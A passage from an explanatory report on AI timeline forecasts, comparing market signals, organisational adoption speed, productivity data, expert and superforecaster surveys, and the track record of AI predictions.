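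Investors may also be wrong. Bond markets are good at pricing events that resemble past ones, and few traders have studied AI forecasts in detail. Those who have can bet against long-term bonds, but they may wait years for a profit while deficits and central banks move the price. The winnings would also matter little if TAI made everyone rich, and nobody could collect them if it killed everyone. A trader can still profit earlier if other investors change their minds, so this problem makes bond prices weaker evidence about when TAI will arrive, but not worthless.

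Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the equation treats all economic growth alike, although the effect on interest rates depends on what the growth brings. If TAI brought only more of today's goods, an extra dollar would be worth less to a rich person in 2040. If it also brought expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Workers who feared losing their wages to AI might also save more. Both effects would hold interest rates down, even if investors expected TAI soon.

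Share prices suggest that investors are more optimistic. They recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. But share prices reflect expected profits, which could differ greatly from AI's effect on the world. Furman observed in Krugman (2026), *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, that customers can easily switch between AI models. If competition keeps prices low, AI could transform the economy while its users get most of the benefit.

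The price of renting chips may be a more direct signal. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if an AI could do everything a human remote worker does, companies would bid up the price of computing towards the value of that work. In spring 2026, an H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities, which is 20 cents per worker-hour. Typical American office wages were around $50 an hour. Rental prices had just risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. The rise shows strong demand, but the price per AI worker-hour was still only about 1/250 of the office wage.

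### How fast organisations can change

Even very capable AI might affect the economy slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than gaps in its abilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work faster.

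Past technologies support the argument. Electricity took decades to raise productivity in manufacturing because many factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Similarly, computers spread through offices long before American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s.

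Safety concerns delay adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After such a failure, a hospital will reasonably test the next tool for longer.

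The main reply is that these technologies were tools, and people had to redesign their work around them. AI that could do a whole job would require much less redesign. A company could give it an email account, the staff manual and a list of duties, as it does with a new remote employee. If established companies were slow to adopt such AI, new companies could start with AI staff and take their customers.

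This reply is strong for office work that companies already contract out, but weaker where the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility or where the work is physical. The supply of computing power would also limit the change at first. Todd estimates that all the world's computing power could run the equivalent of only about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities, roughly 3% of the global workforce. If computing power keeps tripling each year, that limit would rise to a billion in about two years, so the delay would be much shorter than the decades that electricity took.

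AI does not yet do whole jobs reliably. In the first evaluations by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Both sides would therefore expect the slow change seen so far. The history of electricity will be a much poorer guide if AI learns to work without people organising its tasks.

### What flat productivity figures can rule out

The AI industry is still too small to have changed national productivity much. Suppose Americans pay half of the $200 billion in annual AI revenue, or about 0.3% of US GDP, and get twice that much value in return. AI would then have raised output by about 0.6% in total. Because revenue has grown so fast, most of that gain would have come in the past year, but it would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth. Economists could easily miss an effect of that size, especially if companies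 are also spending staff time learning to use AI.

Economists have missed larger changes. In 1998, when a productivity boom driven by information technology was already well under way, Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's (Smith 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*).

The figures are even weaker evidence about thresholds based on research. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company with a few thousand employees before national productivity changed. Flat productivity in 2026 is almost as likely if such a system arrives in 2028 as if it never arrives, and so should hardly change forecasts of its arrival.

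The same figures will soon be more informative about growth. If AI revenue kept tripling and AI were still worth twice what customers paid for it, AI would add about 1.2 percentage points to American growth in the next year and 3.6 in the year after. An effect that large would be hard to miss by the end of 2028. To reach 30% by the end of 2035, the world growth rate would have to double every 1.8 years if it were still 3% at the end of 2029, or every 1.2 years if it were still 3% at the end of 2031.

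## Surveys, forecasting panels and their track record

None of the evidence so far settles the date, so forecasters must judge how much weight to give each kind. Surveys and panels collect these judgements from many people. The answers depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question. Most of the published surveys are older than the evidence from autumn 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

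LEAP most recently asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting other events. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it does.

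According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050. Experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, so they make AGI look closer than the experts think it is. The overall chance by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. If that 20% is spread evenly over 2027 to 2039, about 14% falls before the end of 2035. The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is also spread evenly. These figures are rough, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

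In the same survey, the experts on average saw a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank even higher. Together, these make 35%, the panel's closest estimate of the chance of TAI in Karnofsky's sense. That is nearly twice the chance they gave AGI by about the same date, although a technology usually has its impact after the capability exists.

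Part of the difference comes from the type of average. The 35% is a mean, while the 20% combines medians. If five panellists gave probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, the median would be 20% and the mean would be 35%. The same forecasts can therefore produce both figures when a minority gives much higher probabilities than the rest.

The thresholds also differ. AI could transform science while still failing at a tenth of a lawyer's tasks, and the panel might take years to agree that AGI exists. Some respondents may also have read "technology of the millennium" loosely, to mean only that AI will be very important. The 35% figure answers a vague question about TAI, while the 20% figure answers a more precise question about something narrower. Any figure between the two would be a reasonable single estimate from this panel for 2040.

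### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which polls people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

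The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
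| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the task and occupation milestones narrowed from 69 years in 2023 to 56 in 2024. AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. Respondents may imagine self-contained pieces of work when they read "task", and a whole person with colleagues, clients and legal duties when they read "occupation".

One remedy is to combine the answers to both questions. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts put it at 1% or less by 2048.

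The 2024 survey is the newest in the series, but respondents answered it in December 2024 and AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The respondents had not yet seen coding agents become useful, METR's time horizons or any of the 2026 results in mathematics. Their all-tasks date was five years earlier than the previous survey's, and they would probably give an even earlier date today.

An older poll shows how much the choice of sample and question can affect survey results. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% around 2040–2050 and 90% by 2075. Those dates are close to what researchers said in 2024, and earlier than what AI Impacts' first respondents said in 2016. Comparing surveys by different organisers could therefore suggest that expectations had hardly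 changed, whereas AI Impacts' own series shows a clear shift towards earlier dates.

The only autumn 2026 survey of researchers covered here is small. Between 1 and 9 October, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expects AGI by about 2031 at the latest.

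That is a decade earlier than in AI Impacts' last survey, but the definition is much easier to meet, because AI needs to be good at a wide range of tasks rather than all of them. The respondents' views are also hard to reconcile. Two-thirds expected AGI within five years or thought it had arrived, yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough very soon.

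### Forecasting platforms and individuals

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record, users predict when AI will pass specific tests. The stricter of its two best-known AGI questions requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, answer expert-level questions in many fields, solve programming problems and control a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The weaker question leaves out the robot. Passing either set of tests would not show that AI could do most jobs, let alone that it had transformed the economy.

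ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the stricter question was about November 2033, after users had moved it later. Over a longer period, forecasts have moved earlier. Forethought reproduces a chart in which the average time to AGI on Metaculus falls from about 50 years to about five within five years. Sarma and colleagues add that the same happened for questions that include robots. Few experts changed their minds as quickly, though Metaculus users were also forecasting a more clearly defined target.

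ABC Money also reports that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records, put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041. The article dates this forecast to January 2026, but the team published the same figures in January 2023, so the date is probably a mistake. If so, the forecast is older than GPT-4 and is weak evidence of what the team would think now.

Individual forecasters disagree even when they define the threshold in similar ways. Forethought gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median as 2032 for AI that learns any office job as easily as a person, and Ege Erdil's as 2045 for full automation of remote work. Erdil, whose economic arguments for explosive growth appear earlier, is a useful sceptic on dates because he accepts that AI could eventually have enormous effects. He gives about a 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten years of 2025, according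 to a collection of predictions by the LessWrong blogger jessicata.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner. In 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AI that could come up with new scientific theories, as Einstein did with relativity, was probably three to five years away. Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, the date he had named more than a decade earlier. Hassabis's standard is higher than LEAP's in one respect, because few professionals could come up with such theories.

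Both men lead work at a company that benefits if investors, customers and recruits believe AGI is close. They can also see models and results that outsiders can't. This commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume that they are exaggerating. Legg chose his date long before there was a large AI market to influence, which makes a commercial motive less likely in his case.

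The next table shows how old the forecasts are.

| Forecast | When people made it | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Probably January 2023 | AGI | 2041 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | December 2024 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| Shane Legg | 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
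| Metaculus, stricter question | Early 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | November 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057, or 2050 if before 2100 |
| Cybernews, median respondent | October 2026 | AI matches a trained person at a wide range of tasks | 2029–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | Around 2028 |

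Only the last two rows date from autumn 2026. The others predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the solution of famous problems in mathematics, so they don't reflect that evidence. The AI Futures Project's row is a rough midpoint of the project's 35–65% range for the chance before 2028, and assumes no substantial slowdown.

### Forecasts that people can now score

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but forecasters have made many predictions about benchmarks, revenue and AI use whose dates have passed. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

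Todd was among those who were too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above what most of the panel predicted, but AI reached 53% a year earlier than that.

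The panel made the same mistake even when the deadline was close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the programming problems in 2026 to be 14%. According to Todd, AI had already scored nearly four times that before 2026 began.

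Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can look like a gain of two points rather than a doubling, but if the doubling continues, a score of 10% next becomes 20%, not 12%.

Panel forecasts can become outdated quickly, as LEAP's forecast of time horizons shows. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase that the panel expected over more than eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

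The panel's longer forecast now looks even more cautious. Experts gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, so even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in early 2027.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had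 expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

The same pattern appeared before LEAP, in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity for which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the short-term questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did far better than participants had expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters were again further off than the experts on these benchmarks. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

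Superforecasters' general skill may not transfer well to AI. They often start from how quickly things usually change, which works well for elections and wars but poorly for a technology that is improving exponentially. They seem to have noticed the problem. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and they now expect both AGI and the eight-hour horizon slightly sooner than the experts do.

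Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in another survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on simple computer tasks, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. These respondents had an advantage, because a new OpenAI model had recently raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People seem to predict a year of progress fairly well after a new trend has started, but they seem bad at predicting the start of one.

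Crowds of forecasters also have a good record on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, in which events generally happened about as often as the crowd predicted. But the forecasts showed systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. They also ran from only hours to years ahead, and a good record over months is weak evidence about a question that may take decades to resolve.

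### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders look worse when the only possible grades are hit and miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include three by company leaders:

- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
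- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Sam Altman said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

jessicata also counts the first as false and the second as mostly false. The commenters on jessicata's list disagreed about how to judge Amodei. Some took him to mean lines of code, which AI can produce in any quantity, and others meant code that companies actually use. A prediction can be this vague even when it contains an exact percentage and a deadline.

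Both collections consist of predictions that attracted attention, which forecasts of an ordinary year rarely do. jessicata warns that this selection makes forecasters as a whole look too optimistic. The Ledger's 20% also has little statistical value because it is based on only five settled cases.

Todd's kinder verdict is consistent with these misses because he asks how late the predicted events came. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. A one-year delay makes a six-month prediction wrong but hardly matters to a forecast for 2035. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's three to five years, AGI as he defines it would arrive between 2028 and 2040. But nobody knows whether a ratio based on short-term product predictions holds for much harder goals.

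Amodei's most important prediction is still open. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The outcome will be better evidence of how well company leaders forecast TAI, as opposed to coding tools, than any of the predictions above.

### How forecasters change their minds

Eli Lifland has published more of his revisions than most forecasters. The table follows his median for TED-AI, AI that matches top human experts.

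| Date | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a timelines model, and better scores than he expected on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Final results from that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Spring 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
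| November 2026 | Around 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The spring figure is based on the AI Futures Project's statement that its TED-AI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The last figure is again a rough reading of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave.

During 2025 Lifland pushed his median forecast later by four years, even though AI improved throughout the year. Most of that change came from rebuilding the forecasting model. His forecasts therefore depended as much on how he interpreted the evidence as on the evidence itself, which is a good reason to expect more large revisions.

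A forecaster with a wide distribution should expect new evidence to move it, sometimes by years. A series of changes in the same direction would be suspicious, because a forecaster who can see the next revision coming should make it now. Lifland's median moved in both directions. AI Impacts' all-tasks date moved earlier in every new survey, and the date for all occupations has done so since 2022. The respondents were not the same each time, but the pattern suggests that researchers as a group have been slow to take in the evidence, and that 2042 is too late for the milestone they have in mind.

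The swings also matter less for 2035 than the change in medians suggests. At his most cautious, Lifland still gave TED-AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. That is far above LEAP's 20% by 2039, although TED-AI is in some ways the more demanding threshold. Groups of forecasters disagree with each other more than any one forecaster's views have changed over time.

### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey invitation to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the researchers replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Employees of these companies have seen the newest models and tend to expect AGI sooner. But some of them chose their jobs because they already believed AGI was near, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

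Critics of the survey usually say that people worried about AI are more likely to take part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this has little effect. The invitation for the 2023 survey did not mention risk, and only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier. AI Impacts still describes the forecasts as rough estimates that deserve more careful analysis.

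The organisers of LEAP, a forecasting panel, choose its members, who then forecast for years and see what the others think. This makes their answers more thoughtful but less independent than those of a researcher who spends fifteen minutes on a survey.

### How the question affects the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely a milestone is to arrive by a given year, and others for the year by which it will have a given probability of arriving. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years, although a person with a clear view should describe the same distribution either way. Most respondents therefore seem to work out an answer on the spot, and a difference between medians of 2042 and 2050 is too small to take seriously unless the questions were identical.

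The options a survey offers can also influence its result. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match the world at the end of 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that even the slow scenario involves considerable progress. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose it anyway, and readers could mistake that choice for a forecast of steady improvement.

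The institute also had to correct its report of the answers. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, but the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. Someone certain that 23% of panellists will choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes the correction, which followed criticism from the blogger titotal. The AGI question avoids this particular problem because respondents directly estimate the probability of a majority.

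### Agreement among forecasters

Sarma and colleagues think the case for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, prediction platforms and compute models have all moved in the same direction. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but Metaculus users read the AI Futures Project, which uses METR's measurements, and LEAP's members have often read all three. The AI Futures Project has also said that it gives a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expect automated research sooner than it does.

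Learning from well-informed people is sensible, but it makes their agreement less informative. If *n* forecasters each have a typical error of σ years, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If ten forecasters each have a typical error of five years and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about 1.6 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 3.7 years, and a thousand more forecasters would reduce that only to 3.5. More forecasters would not correct an error they all share, such as misreading the same METR result.

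Herding can also make forecast dates later. In 2022, a superforecaster who privately expected AGI in 2030 might have given a later date to avoid looking foolish. The caution of most earlier forecasts could therefore have spread through herding as much as the alarm of November 2026 did.

### From benchmarks to social effects

If experts have repeatedly underestimated AI, one could move their dates earlier. In 2026, the panel's conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away. Cutting that to a third, a smaller correction than the FrontierMath forecasts would have needed, brings it to 2034. This is reasonable only if the same people also underestimate how fast AI changes work and society.

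There is some evidence that forecasters predict AI's use at work and revenue more accurately than its test scores. According to Todd, most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. These errors are much smaller than those on the mathematics and programming tests. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion by the end of the year now looks too high.

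The cautious forecasters were right about the economy as a whole. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Another of the Ledger's misses is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI became very good at reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and doctors, handle unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes.

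Many forecasters expect this gap between ability and effect to persist even if AI advances quickly. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth in three scenarios for AI up to 2030. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year, even in the rapid-progress scenario. He suspects they were partly promoting their own business.

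The success of past economic forecasts gives only limited support to this view, because AI cannot yet do most people's jobs, which made it easy to predict no effect. Correcting for past errors is therefore well justified for thresholds that depend on ability, such as an Automated Coder or TED-AI, but much harder to justify for explosive growth, where forecasters have not yet made a comparable mistake or faced a real test.
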